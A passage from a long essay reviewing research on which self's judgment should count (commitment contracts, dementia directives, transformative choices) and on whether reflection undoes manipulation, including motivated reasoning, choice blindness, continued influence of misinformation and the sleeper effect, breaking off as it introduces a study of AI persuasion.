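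In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022) asked whether demand for commitments shows self-knowledge. They offered 1,248 members of a gym contracts that paid them only if they went often enough, when they could have had the same money with no conditions. Many accepted, and they exercised more as a result. But about half of those who accepted a contract to go more also accepted one that paid them only if they went less. It is hard to find a self-control problem that would make both worth having. Some people probably misjudged what the contracts were worth, or accepted them just because they were offered. Take-up had little connection with measures of present bias or of people's awareness of it. Demand for the contracts fell when the researchers gave members information that made them more aware of their inconsistency.

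In *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2020) studied customers of two grocery delivery programmes. About half accepted an offer to lock in their advance orders, and those whose choices changed most between the advance order and the later one were less likely to accept. So whether a person signs a commitment contract is weak evidence of which self they side with. If a poker site sold "stay away" contracts, it could not conclude that players who declined them endorsed its invitations.

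### When calm hides what matters

Most people would side with Ulysses before the song over Ulysses during it, and statutory withdrawal periods for purchases are based on a similar trust in the buyer who has cooled off. In some cases that trust seems misplaced. Schelling discussed a pregnant woman who asks her obstetrician to withhold anaesthetic during the birth even if she begs for it. Christensen-Szalanski (1984) studied real preferences by asking women repeatedly about pain relief. A month before the birth and in early labour, they tended to want to avoid anaesthesia. In active labour they wanted it, and a month after the birth their preferences had moved back toward avoiding it.

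A count of time-slices goes against the woman in pain, but she is the only one who can feel how bad the pain is, which is surely relevant to whether she should have something for it. Read and van Leeuwen cite an experiment in which people who had never held a hand in ice water greatly underestimated how much it would hurt. Ariely and Loewenstein describe another in which people receiving maintenance treatment for heroin addiction valued an extra dose, to be taken a week later, about half as highly if they had just had their regular dose as if they were still waiting for it. Calm people are bad at weighing pain or cravings they aren't feeling. Carlsmith's piano buyer, who would give his money away if he vividly imagined the lives it could save, may have the same trouble.

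On Sobel's account, calm is an improvement only when it helps people see what an option is like. It helps the woman who watched a frightening video about her neighbour, because she could learn little from her fear about what the neighbour had done. But for a woman in labour, the pain is a large part of what she has to decide about.

Dementia raises the question when a person's earlier and later selves can't discuss it. In 1991 a medical student, Andrew Firlik, described Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who spent her days opening a mystery novel at random pages, painting the same picture and eating peanut butter and jelly sandwiches. He thought her one of the happiest people he had known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked readers to suppose that years earlier, when she was fully competent, Margo had signed an instruction refusing treatment for any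 life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's. In his hypothetical, she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would easily cure.

Dworkin thought Margo's doctors should follow the instruction. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich, from critical interests, which concern whether one's life as a whole goes well by one's own standards. Margo can still enjoy experiences, but she can no longer form a view about her life as a whole. Her earlier view is the only one she has formed, and Dworkin thought respecting her autonomy meant acting on it, however cheerful she is now.

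Rebecca Dresser, a specialist in law and medical ethics, disagreed in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), arguing that many people take life a day at a time and have no strong wish for it to make a coherent story. When Margo signed her instructions, she could not have known what her life with dementia would be like, and the law doesn't require people who write such instructions to be as well informed as patients who refuse treatment on the spot. Some philosophers would say that Margo has lost so much memory and character that she is no longer the same person, in which case one person is deciding another's death. Dresser would have doctors base their decisions on the patient's present interests.

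They disagree partly about which loss is worse. Dworkin fears that the last and least reflective part of a life will override everything the person cared about, while Dresser fears that a contented woman will die because of an ill-informed guess. Neither can appeal to what Margo would say on reflection without first choosing whether the earlier or the present Margo should reflect. In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), Agnieszka Jaworska made the choice less stark. She argued that many patients in the earlier stages of the disease can still value things, rather than merely want them, even after they have lost their grasp of their lives as a whole, so they have present values to weigh against their earlier ones.

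Under the reflective endorsement test, the later judge must be able to reason, so Margo's contentment doesn't count as a verdict. The only remaining candidate is the signer, who could judge but lacked the experience.

### Choices that make their own supporters

Margo's disease changed her without her consent, but people also choose to be changed. In *Big Decisions* (2006), the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit describes a man who hesitated to have children because he didn't want to become as boring as his friends had after having theirs. He eventually had a child, became just as boring, and was happy. His later self endorses the decision, but his earlier self would have been dismayed by the result, and he might have been equally content if he had stayed childless.

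L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that ordinary methods of choosing fail here. Her opening example is an offer to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted say that it is wonderful and that no human could understand what it is like. A person can't judge the experience sensibly by imagining it, and it would also change what they value. Paul calls an experience transformative when both are true of it, and thinks having a first child often is.

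Even if nearly all vampires say they are glad they changed, their testimony is weaker evidence than it seems, because the change produced the tastes they judge by. They would say the same if vampirism simply made its victims approve of being vampires. Paul also objects that someone who lets satisfaction surveys settle such a personal matter has stopped deciding from their own point of view. She suggests they ask instead whether they want to find out what the new life is like and who they would become. That question gives a person a way to choose, but it doesn't help an outsider decide whether a vampire's sales pitch exploited anyone.

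Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposed that a person value each option by a weighted average of how good it seems to their past, present and future selves, including the future selves that the option would create. Leaving out past selves, suppose that Ullmann-Margalit's man currently rates having a child at 4 out of 10 and staying childless at 6. He would come to rate having a child at 9 if he had one, and childlessness at 7 if he didn't. With equal weights, having a child scores (4 + 9) / 2 = 6.5, and staying childless scores (6 + 7) / 2 = 6.5. Any extra weight on his present self favors staying childless, and any extra weight on his future selves favors having a child.

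The calculation assumes that a 9 from the father means the same as a 9 from the childless man, which is hard to establish. A test that considers only the later self's judgment amounts to giving the present self zero weight in this calculation. Under such a test, a recruiter for a monastery whose monks reliably end up content can never have exploited them.

### Setting some choices aside as mistaken

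Economists face the same difficulty when they judge policies by what people choose, because people choose differently at different times. Many who study present bias judge a person's welfare with β set to 1, as though the person gave no special weight to the present. This approach assumes that the planner has authority over the eater.

Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, tried to avoid the assumption. They describe each choice by the options available and by its "ancillary conditions", such as the hour or the order of the menu, which may affect what a person picks but aren't part of what they get. One option is unambiguously better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the conditions. The rule doesn't rank the apple against the chocolate, because the person chooses each on one of the two days. It would rank a stale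 bar that gives 50 now and 50 later below both, because the bar is worth 75 on the day and 50 a week ahead, less than either of the others at both times.

A rule that requires unanimity may leave many options unranked. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow economists to set aside a choice if there is independent evidence, for instance from psychology or neuroscience, that the person misunderstood the options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look left before crossing the road and step in front of a car coming from the right. Nobody concludes that these visitors wanted to be hit, because a failure of attention kept them from seeing what they were choosing.

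The rule would set aside Nadia's Sunday choice if she believed the friendly regulars were ordinary players when the poker site was paying them. Loneliness alone would not be enough, because a lonely person can still understand what a poker table offers. The rule may also set aside the cold self's choice, for example if a woman deciding before labour can't grasp how much it will hurt.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, thought that this approach relied on a mistaken picture of people, in which a rational agent with consistent preferences sits inside a faulty psychological shell and the economist's job is to correct for the shell. They consider a cafeteria customer who takes cake when the cake is at the front of the display, and fruit when the fruit is. They imagine a "SuperReasoner" with the customer's tastes but with perfect information,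 attention and reasoning. Logic doesn't require the SuperReasoner to want the same dessert wherever the cake stands. It may want cake more when cake is nearby, and that preference isn't an error the economist should correct.

This criticism does less damage to Bernheim and Rangel than to economists who claim to recover a person's true preferences. Bernheim and Rangel's rule requires only choices and evidence of misunderstanding, and they accept that it may leave options unranked. The London pedestrian made a mistake about traffic even if nobody has an inner rational agent. The criticism does undermine the hope that the remaining choices will agree once all such mistakes are gone. It also applies to the reflective endorsement test if its user assumes that a rested, informed and calm person must already have a single verdict.

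### Asking at more than one time

A tester working with real people can fix the endorsing moment before seeing any results. The researchers with the two leaflets about closing a street could announce that they will count answers given one week later, after lunch. The choice is still somewhat arbitrary, since someone else might have picked a month, but the researchers can no longer search for the moment that gives the answer they want. The time of day is worth specifying because hunger can change people's choices. Neuroscience News' *Don’t make major decisions on an empty stomach* describes a study at the University of Dundee in which people were normally willing to wait 35 days to double a reward but only 3 days when hungry, and the effect was not limited to food.

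The tester should also write down the immediate judgment when the person makes it, because someone who misremembers giving in to an impulse can't later reject having done so. *Miért halogatunk vagy értékeljük túl az azonnali nyereséget* (2026), an article by the researchers in the Hungarian financial outlet Portfolio, describes an experiment in which students chose between 10,000 forints soon and a larger sum later, first with both payments in the future and then with the smaller one available at once. When asked afterwards what they had chosen, students who had shown present bias tended to remember being more patient than they had been, especially when immediate money had been on offer.

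Another option is to ask at several moments and require agreement, which is close to Bernheim and Rangel's rule. This is demanding, and its effect depends on whether the agreement is needed to call a message an exploit or to clear it. Suppose a tester interviews 100 people an hour, a week and a year after a message changed their minds. At each interview 60 of them reject its effect, but not always the same 60: 35 people reject it all three times, 25 twice, 25 once and 15 never. The message counts as an exploit for 35 people if the tester requires them to reject its effect every time, but for 85 if the tester clears it only for people who never reject its effect.

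The 50 people in between have no settled verdict, and the tester can report them as a separate group, along with when they changed their minds. This is more useful than an average to anyone who has to act on the result. A regulator might worry much more about a message people regret every Monday than about one they regretted once and later came to value.

Repeated interviews help less when a message changes its reader permanently, because the reader may approve of the change in every later interview. The tester then also needs to interview readers before they see the message, and to interview similar people who received the baseline input instead. If people who became monks after reading the message are glad they joined, and people who got an ordinary leaflet are glad they didn't, the report should give both findings and say which group's approval, if either, decided the result.

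## Whether thinking longer undoes a manipulated judgment

Letting a person's later verdict overrule their first one assumes that the thinking in between tends to weaken bad influence. Psychologists disagree about whether it does. Most of their evidence comes from studies of how people judge political news and statistics, where researchers can mark answers right or wrong.

Pennycook and Rand (2019), in *Lazy, not biased*, argue that people fall for misleading claims because they don't stop to think, and would mostly correct themselves if they did. They call this the classical account of reasoning. The legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues argue instead that people use reasoning to protect beliefs that mark them as members of their group, so better reasoners defend their side better and end up further from their opponents.

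The two accounts lead to different predictions about the woman who came to distrust her neighbour after watching a video. A week of thought should help her if she was merely careless, but if distrusting people like him is part of belonging to her political camp, she may spend the week collecting reasons for her distrust.

### Reflective people and fake headlines

The Cognitive Reflection Test measures how readily someone checks a tempting answer. In one question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the test-taker has to find the price of the ball. The right answer is 5 cents, but most people say 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

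Pennycook and Rand gave seven questions of this sort to 802 people, and later to another 2,644, all recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The participants also rated the accuracy of real headlines and of fabricated ones that had spread on social media. People who scored higher on the reflection test were better at telling real headlines from fabricated ones, with correlations of 0.27 in the first study and 0.22 in the second.

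Good reasoners were not especially likely to believe fabricated stories that suited their side, although Kahan's account predicts that they would be. Among people who preferred Hillary Clinton to Donald Trump, higher scorers gave lower ratings to fabricated stories that favoured Democrats (correlations of −0.25 and −0.20). Among those who preferred Trump, the correlations for pro-Republican fabrications were −0.08 and −0.14, the first too small to distinguish from zero.

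Pennycook and Rand then looked at the headlines one by one and found that higher scorers were more doubtful of implausible headlines and more accepting of plausible ones, whichever party a headline favoured. They seem to have been checking each claim against what they already knew. This check works well on most fabricated stories that go viral, because they are outlandish. Reflective readers would presumably be less likely to doubt a believable fabrication, and someone trying to manipulate them would write that kind.

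*Beyond "fake news"* (Ross, Rand and Pennycook, 2021) also tested hyperpartisan headlines, which slant coverage of real events and so are a little closer to ordinary manipulation than false headlines are. Across two studies with 1,973 Americans, higher reflection scores were usually associated with a better ability to tell true headlines from false and hyperpartisan ones, and never with a worse one.

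A larger analysis also partly supports Kahan's side. Sultan and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility to Online Misinformation*, pooled about 256,000 judgments by 11,561 Americans in 31 experiments. They separated the ability to tell true news from false from the general tendency to call news true. People with higher analytical scores were better at telling true news from false. But people were more inclined to call a headline true, whether or not it was true, when it suited their politics, and this bias was greater among those with higher analytical scores.

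All these studies compare different people. Those who score well on the reflection test may also read more news or be better educated. The correlations survive controls for some of these differences, but they can't show what would happen if the same person thought for longer.

### Two answers from the same person

*Fake news, fast and slow* (Bago, Rand and Pennycook, 2020) tested that directly by asking people about each headline twice. Before the first answer, participants memorized a pattern of five dots in a four-by-four grid, to occupy part of their attention. They then had seven seconds to say whether the headline accurately described a real event. Afterward they judged the same headline again, with no dots and no deadline. Another group answered only once, without time pressure. The main experiment had 1,012 participants, who each judged 16 political headlines, and a pre-test on politically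 neutral headlines had 623.

Bago and colleagues' coefficients imply that the odds of calling a false headline accurate fell by about a third between the first and second answers, while belief in true headlines barely changed. The improvement was about the same whether or not the headline suited the participant's party. Participants who had done well on the reflection test gained more from the extra time.

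Participants believed politically congenial headlines more than uncongenial ones, and the gap was almost exactly as large in their second answers as in their first. The data don't exclude a small change, of up to roughly 15 to 20% in the odds in either direction. Still, the result fits neither account well. Kahan's account predicts that the gap should grow. The result would also disappoint a tester who hoped that reflection would remove partisan influence, because a message that works by appealing to party loyalty could keep its effect however long people think in this way.

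The seven-second limit was the average reading time in an earlier test, so slower readers may not have finished some headlines before they had to answer. Some of the improvement could come from having time to finish the headline rather than from thinking about it. Belief in the false headlines was also low to begin with, and the researchers acknowledged that their sample might lack the people most easily misled.

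Giving a quick answer also seems to have affected the later one. For headlines that went against their politics, people who had first answered in a hurry ended up somewhat less accurate than people who had answered only once. They may have been reluctant to abandon a position they had already stated. Anyone applying the reflective endorsement test needs to record the immediate judgment, because people misremember their earlier choices, but asking for it can anchor the reflective judgment. A sensible precaution is to add a group who see the same message and give only the reflective judgment.

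### Numeracy and the gun-control table

The best-known evidence for the motivated-reasoning account comes from a small arithmetic problem. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* (2024) gives an example with invented numbers for cities with and without gun control. The last column is calculated from those numbers.

| | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share of cities where crime rose |
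|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Cities without it | 107 | 21 | 84% |

In the table, crime rose in a smaller share of the cities with gun control than of the cities without it, which is evidence that gun control reduces crime. Someone who only glances at the table may conclude the opposite, because crime rose in most of the cities with gun control, and in more cities with it than without it (223 against 107).

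Kahan and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, gave a problem of this kind to 1,111 American adults. Some people got a version about a ban on carrying concealed handguns, and others a version about a cream for skin rashes. The researchers swapped the column headings for half of each group, so that the same numbers supported the opposite conclusion. A separate nine-question test measured numeracy, meaning skill with numbers and a habit of using them carefully.

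Most answers to the problem (59%) were wrong. People who were better with numbers did better on the skin cream version whichever answer was correct, but on the handgun ban version numeracy helped mainly when the correct answer suited the person's politics. Highly numerate partisans were 45 percentage points more likely to find the right answer when it favoured their side than when it favoured the other, compared with 25 points for partisans with low numeracy. The 20-point difference between those figures has a margin of error of 16 points, so the true effect could be quite small.

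Kahan and colleagues explained the pattern by proposing that the skilled participants worked out the ratios only when they disliked the answer they got at first glance. When they liked it, they stopped there and got the problem wrong along with everyone else. If people review a manipulated judgment the same way, they will look hard at the parts they dislike and leave the rest alone.

Most replications have not supported the finding. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, found that people's politics affected their answers but that numeracy didn't make this worse. A 2017 guest post on the site of Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project questioned whether their experiment was a convincing replication. Kahan and Ellen Peters argued the same year that reports of failure were greatly exaggerated, since small convenience samples might miss the effect. An independent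 team found the effect in Australia. Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, gave 1,114 people tables about masks, vaccines and lockdowns and found hardly any difference between Democrats and Republicans, which left little for numeracy to magnify.

Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, tried to settle the argument about samples. They used a panel chosen to represent the American population, and checked with one of the original researchers that it was good enough. Their 2,355 participants each saw a table on one of five divisive topics. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics. Numeracy helped equally whether or not it did, and the interaction that Kahan and colleagues had reported was almost exactly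 zero (0.002, p = .94). On gun control itself, the political gap was 19 points among less numerate people and 2 points among more numerate ones, which is the opposite of the pattern Kahan and colleagues reported, although the difference between these gaps wasn't statistically significant.

This is better evidence than the original study. It suggests that skilled reasoners are neither more nor less swayed by their politics than others when they face unwelcome data, since the political gap was about 9 points at every level of skill.

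### Loyalty or prior belief

*Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2021) raises another problem with the original design. People on opposite political sides also hold different factual beliefs. A woman who has read ten reports that gun bans reduce crime has a reason to double-check a table that seems to show the reverse. An observer who knew only how she voted would attribute her extra care to party loyalty.

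In three studies, they measured people's prior factual beliefs and controlled for them. Political identity still affected people's reasoning, but they found no sign that it affected sophisticated people more. Sophisticated people relied more on their prior beliefs. Stagnaro and colleagues also checked this and found no such difference, though identity still had an effect of about 8 points after they controlled for beliefs.

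Two people can respond to the same evidence without bias and still disagree strongly. Suppose Ana is 80% sure that bans reduce crime, and Ben is 20% sure. Both hear from a source that is right two times out of three, and the source says the claim is false. Each should halve their odds that it is true. Ana goes from 4 to 1 down to 2 to 1, or 67%, and Ben goes from 1 to 4 down to 1 to 8, or 11%. In *Bayesian or biased?* (2020), Tappin, Pennycook and Rand gave people imperfect signals about political questions and compared their responses with a benchmark of this kind. Those who did better on the reflection test finished closer to the benchmark, and there was little evidence that thinking made political bias worse.

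Borghi, Tappin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind over bias*, reached a similar conclusion from ratings of nearly 5,000 news messages by 504 people in Britain. The association between reflection and motivated reasoning was probably small, and on political topics it was more likely to be negative than positive.

Relying on prior beliefs, though sensible when they are sound, is a weakness when an earlier message planted them. Once the video has made the woman think badly of her neighbour, his account of events surprises her, and she may examine it more sceptically than she examined the video. She could reason without error from that point and still confirm the bad opinion the video gave her.

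### Thought that changes a preference

Unlike questions about headlines and tables, questions about whom to like or what to want often have no right answer, and thinking about such a question can change the attitude that a person is supposed to be examining.

In *Self-Generated Attitude Change* (1978), the psychologist Abraham Tesser reviewed experiments on how thought alone changes attitudes. In one, participants heard from a partner who came across as either likeable or unpleasant. Some then thought about the partner while others did a distracting task. Those who thought about the partner came to like a likeable one more and an unpleasant one less. Tesser proposed that people thinking alone bring to mind more beliefs that fit their first impression and reinterpret the ones that don't.

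This is a serious problem for an idealization that gives people only more time. If the woman broods about her neighbour for a week and learns nothing new, her distrust may well grow, and under the verdict version of the test she would count as standing by it. Comparing her with a group who read a sober report would help only partly, since they would brood too, starting from a milder impression.

Asking people for reasons can do another kind of harm. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking Too Much*, had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that *Consumer Reports* experts had already ranked. Students who simply rated the jams agreed fairly well with the experts (average correlation 0.55). Students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed much less (0.11). Wilson and Schooler thought people listed whatever was easy to put into words, such as chunkiness, and then adjusted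 their liking to match the list.

One could fairly object that a student who disagrees with an expert about jam hasn't made a mistake. *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, a 1993 study by Wilson and five colleagues, avoids this objection by letting students judge their own choices. They chose a poster to take home, either a reproduction of a painting or something humorous. Those who had to give reasons were more likely to pick a humorous one, and a few weeks later they were less pleased with their choice than students who had just chosen. A full-information theorist could reply that listing reasons isn't the same as learning what it is like to live with a poster, and that the students who went by feeling predicted that better. That seems right, but many ordinary methods for making careful decisions ask people to write down their reasons.

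### Defending an answer one never gave

Choice-blindness experiments begin by secretly changing a person's answer. Before the Swedish election of 2010, Hall and colleagues surveyed 162 voters on issues that divided the left and right coalitions. The experimenters used sleight of hand to replace some answers with ones that favoured the opposite side, then asked the voters to explain them. *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013) reports that voters noticed at most 22% of the changes, that many argued fluently for policies they had rejected minutes before, and that 92% accepted the false overall score as their own.

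*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg et al., 2018) tested whether the switched answers last. The experimenters altered some of the answers of 140 people to indicate the opposite position. One group only had to confirm the answers, while the other also had to give arguments for them. Participants corrected about half of the changes. They rated the same issues again later in the session and a week afterwards. Both groups had moved toward the altered answers, and the group that gave arguments had moved considerably further. A second experiment with 232 people gave the same results.

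A tester might choose to wait a week, and these people had spent part of that week reasoning about the issue. Under the verdict version of the test, many would have repeated the altered view, so the manipulation would not have counted as an exploit. The influence version might well catch it, because few people would be happy to learn that their opinion began as a stranger's trick. Even then, someone might answer that they had found good arguments and now agreed with them.

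The second experiment also gave the lazy-thinking account some support. People with better analytical skills corrected more of the switched answers, whereas people more involved in politics did not. Analytical skill seems to help people notice that something is wrong, but for those who didn't notice, reasoning strengthened the new view.

### Reconsidering when nobody is persuading

People also change choices that no one has manipulated. Economists have studied this by showing people inconsistencies in their own choices, like Francene's circular ranking of cities.

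Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, first asked people, with money at stake, which rules they wanted their decisions to follow. One rule was that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. The participants then chose between lotteries. Whenever their choices broke a rule they had adopted, the researchers pointed it out and let them change the choices, give up the rule or leave the conflict as it was. Most people had adopted the standard rules, and many revised their choices to fit them.

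Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) used a similar method in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asking 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical decisions about retirement savings. After the students reconsidered, their choices were on average more consistent with almost all the rules of standard decision theory. The exception was a rule connected with regret. Reconsidering may have revealed a real preference that the theory leaves out.

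But in an older experiment, reported in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (Slovic and Tversky, 1974), most people who had broken a rule kept breaking it after reading a written argument for it and another against it. The rule was that two gambles should be compared only by the outcomes in which they differ. The rules in the later experiments may have been easier to accept because the researchers split them into simple steps, or because participants who are told about an inconsistency suspect that the experimenter wants it gone.

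In these experiments, many people revised a choice when someone pointed out a conflict in it, even though nobody had tried to exploit them. This is another reason for the reflective endorsement test to compare residents who read the optimized leaflet about closing a street with those who read the ordinary one.

### What kind of thought helps

Thinking longer helped most clearly when people had first answered without paying proper attention and already knew enough to see the mistake. Bago and colleagues gave participants no new facts between the two answers, but they already knew roughly how politicians behave and what newspapers report. A resident who has never thought about traffic knows much less about it, and would probably gain more from an hour with the cost figures than from an hour of thinking without them.

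It also matters whether people look for reasons they might be wrong. In *Considering the Opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty mixed evidence about whether it deters murder. People became noticeably more even-handed when asked whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had pointed in the other direction, while asking them to be fair and unbiased did little. The question made people check the evidence they liked, the step that Kahan and colleagues thought skilled partisans left out. The woman with the suspect neighbour could similarly be asked what she would have made of the video if it had shown a friend. Talking to people who disagree may have a similar effect, though a group can also agree on a mistake.

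The choice-blindness results suggest that people should see an accurate record of their original answer before anyone asks them to defend it. Wilson's results suggest waiting before asking for reasons, at least about matters of taste. A tester could also let half of the participants reconsider without writing anything down. If the two halves reach different verdicts, asking for reasons has changed some people's minds.

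Even under good conditions, thinking longer does not undo the effect of some messages. If a leaflet understates the cost of closing the street, a resident with the accounts can find the error. But if the leaflet makes the same resident fonder of quiet streets, there is nothing to correct, and an hour's careful thought may leave that fondness unchanged or strengthen it.

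## Effects that survive correction or grow with time

People who learn that a claim is false often go on reasoning as if it were true, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. A leaflet that understates the cost of closing a street may therefore still influence readers after it is corrected, even though it seems easier to deal with than one that makes people fond of quiet streets, because anyone with the accounts can show the error.

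### The warehouse fire

In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, Johnson and Seifert (1994) had people read a series of short reports about a warehouse fire. One report said that a closet held cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Readers then answered questions such as why the fire burned so fiercely. Many still mentioned the paint and gas, including readers who could repeat the correction when asked about it directly.

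One explanation is that readers have already drawn conclusions from the paint, such as that the owner was careless, and can't find and undo them all when the correction arrives. If so, an early correction should work better because it leaves less to undo, but Johnson and Seifert found that readers who got the correction immediately made as many inferences from the paint and gas as readers who got it later in the story.

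Another explanation is that the correction leaves a gap in the reader's situation model, the picture of what happened and why that a person builds while following a story. Without the paint, the fire has no cause, and a reader may prefer a discredited explanation to none. This fits the finding that false information has more influence when it explains the event, and less when the correction supplies another cause, such as arson. Even then the effect often doesn't disappear, as Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026) note in *The continued influence effect and situation models*.

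In the main rival account, people keep both the claim and the correction in memory, but the claim comes to mind automatically, while recalling the correction takes effort and sometimes fails. Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation*, found that people updated their beliefs extremely well right after a correction but rarely sustained the change. Those who forgot the correction were more likely to return to their earlier beliefs.

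Hey and colleagues tested the two accounts against each other. They gave 435 people a news story about a waterworks closing, in which either a journalist or a blogger made a claim and either a journalist or a blogger retracted it. Some readers learned who was speaking before each statement, and others only afterwards. If the effect arises when people search their memory for an answer, a source's credibility should matter even to readers who learned it late. Credibility mattered only to readers who knew it in advance, largely because it changed their situation models, which the researchers had measured during the story. Some of the other results were harder to explain by changes in situation models alone. The two accounts are compatible, and forgetting may matter more after a month than after ten minutes.

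Anyone running the reflective endorsement test should care which account is right, because each suggests a different remedy. Suppose the video claimed that the woman's neighbour comes home at four in the morning because he has been breaking into houses. She then learns that the burglaries never happened. If she has forgotten this by the next week, a reminder should help. If the correction left her with no explanation for his late returns, she needs to hear that he works nights. A tester who gives her only the correction may record a lasting distrust that she would drop if she learned about his job.

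On average, though, corrections remove most of the effect of misinformation. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a remaining effect of r = −0.05 (p = .045), or about 2 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 20. Corrections worked less well when the false claim came from a credible source, had been encountered several times, or had gone uncorrected for a while. The last finding seems to conflict with Johnson and Seifert's, but their delay lasted only a few more reports in the same story.

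Researchers still dispute how well corrections work. In 2025 Butler and others argued in *Nature Human Behaviour* that corrections of misinformation about science are effective, and Chan and Albarracin (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, defended a meta-analysis that had reached a less favourable conclusion. Such disputes are hard to follow without knowing the comparison group. People who receive a correction can believe a false claim much less than people who receive none, but still more than people who never saw the claim. The reflective endorsement test requires a comparison with people who never saw it.

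### A false score that outlasts its debriefing

The false information can also be about oneself. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, asked female students to tell real suicide notes from invented ones, an unfamiliar task, and then falsely told some that they had done well and others that they had done badly. The experimenters then explained thoroughly that they had fixed the scores in advance and at random. The students still judged their ability in line with the score, an effect known as belief perseverance. In one of the two experiments, other students watched the session and overheard the debriefing, and they also kept their first impressions of the performer.

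The researchers suspected that people explain the score to themselves and then keep the explanation. A student who hears that she did well may remember that friends confide in her, which is still true after the debriefing discredits the score. Something similar may have happened in the choice-blindness experiments, where people who argued for a secretly switched answer moved further towards it.

A fuller debriefing, in which the experimenters also described belief perseverance and how it comes about, was generally enough to eliminate the students' false beliefs about themselves. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard had in effect moved from correcting a fact to explaining an influence, as the influence version of the test requires. Someone who keeps a judgment after a plain correction may therefore still reject it after learning how the input worked. However, describing the error also shows students which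 answer would be free of it, and some may simply have given that answer.

### Accepting the correction and keeping the attitude

A false claim can keep affecting people's attitudes after they stop believing it. *Belief Echoes* (Thorson, 2016) reports three experiments in which people read something damaging about a politician and then learned that it was false. The correction effectively discredited the claim, but the claim still affected their attitudes to the politician, even when the correction followed immediately.

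Thorson's results suggest that these echoes can arise in two ways. The bad feeling may outlast its cause, or people may reason from the accusation, for example by supposing that a politician who attracts one charge has probably done something else wrong. On reflection, few people would endorse the leftover feeling, but some might well endorse the reasoning, at least until they learned that an experimenter had invented the charge.

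van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Corrections (Partly) Fail*, propose that people make further inferences from a false report and don't take them back. On hearing that a councillor took a bribe, a reader may decide that he is the greedy type. The retraction removes the bribe, but it doesn't mention greed.

The evidence about impressions of people is less consistent than the evidence about events. Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues, in *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates*, studied the continued influence of accusations using mock social media posts about fictional politicians. *Did he or didn't he?* notes that some studies find a continued influence on impressions and others don't. One possible reason is that a retracted accusation keeps affecting impressions only when it fits what else people have heard. If so, a correction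 is less likely to undo the video's effect when the neighbour already seemed furtive.

### Messages that gain force

In 1949 Carl Hovland and his colleagues described a sleeper effect, in which a message from an untrustworthy source persuades people more after a delay than it did at first. The source is a discounting cue, or a reason to distrust the message.

For example, suppose a leaflet's arguments for closing the street would raise approval by 20 points on their own, but readers then learn that a building firm with a contract at stake paid for it. This lowers approval by 15 points, leaving a net rise of 5. Two months later, the arguments still raise approval by 12 points, but most readers have forgotten who paid, so the firm's involvement lowers it by only 2. The net rise has doubled to 10 points, although nobody has given readers a new reason to support the closure.

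To show that an effect grows with time, a study has to find that the message from the distrusted source becomes more persuasive. A narrowing gap between readers of trusted and distrusted sources isn't enough, because the gap also narrows if the trusted message's effect fades while the distrusted message's effect stays the same.

Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, pooled the available studies and found that persuasion rose over time when both the arguments and the cue to discount them had made a strong impression at first. Both are needed because the effect appears when good arguments persuade people later, after a strong cue has initially held them back. The rise was greater among people with more ability or motivation to think about the message, and among those who received the cue after the message. People who know in advance that a source is unreliable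 probably resist the arguments as they read, and so have less to remember.

*Persuasion and attitude change*, an introductory textbook chapter, adds that the effect required subjects to rate the communicator's trustworthiness right after the cue, and concludes that it is a by-product of special conditions. That is probably right for ordinary advertising, but a careful tester who applies the influence version nearly creates those conditions. The tester has someone read a persuasive message attentively, explains how its author made it, and immediately asks what they think of that. The explanation is a discounting cue. A person who sincerely rejects the message at that point may find it more convincing months later.

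### How long AI persuasion lasts

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, followed people for longer than earlier studies of AI conversation. About 4,000 people discussed British policies by text with an AI or a human persuader, for a median of 14 minutes. The human persuaders ranged from online survey workers to champion debaters and professional canvassers. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political, which served as the baseline input. Everyone rated a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

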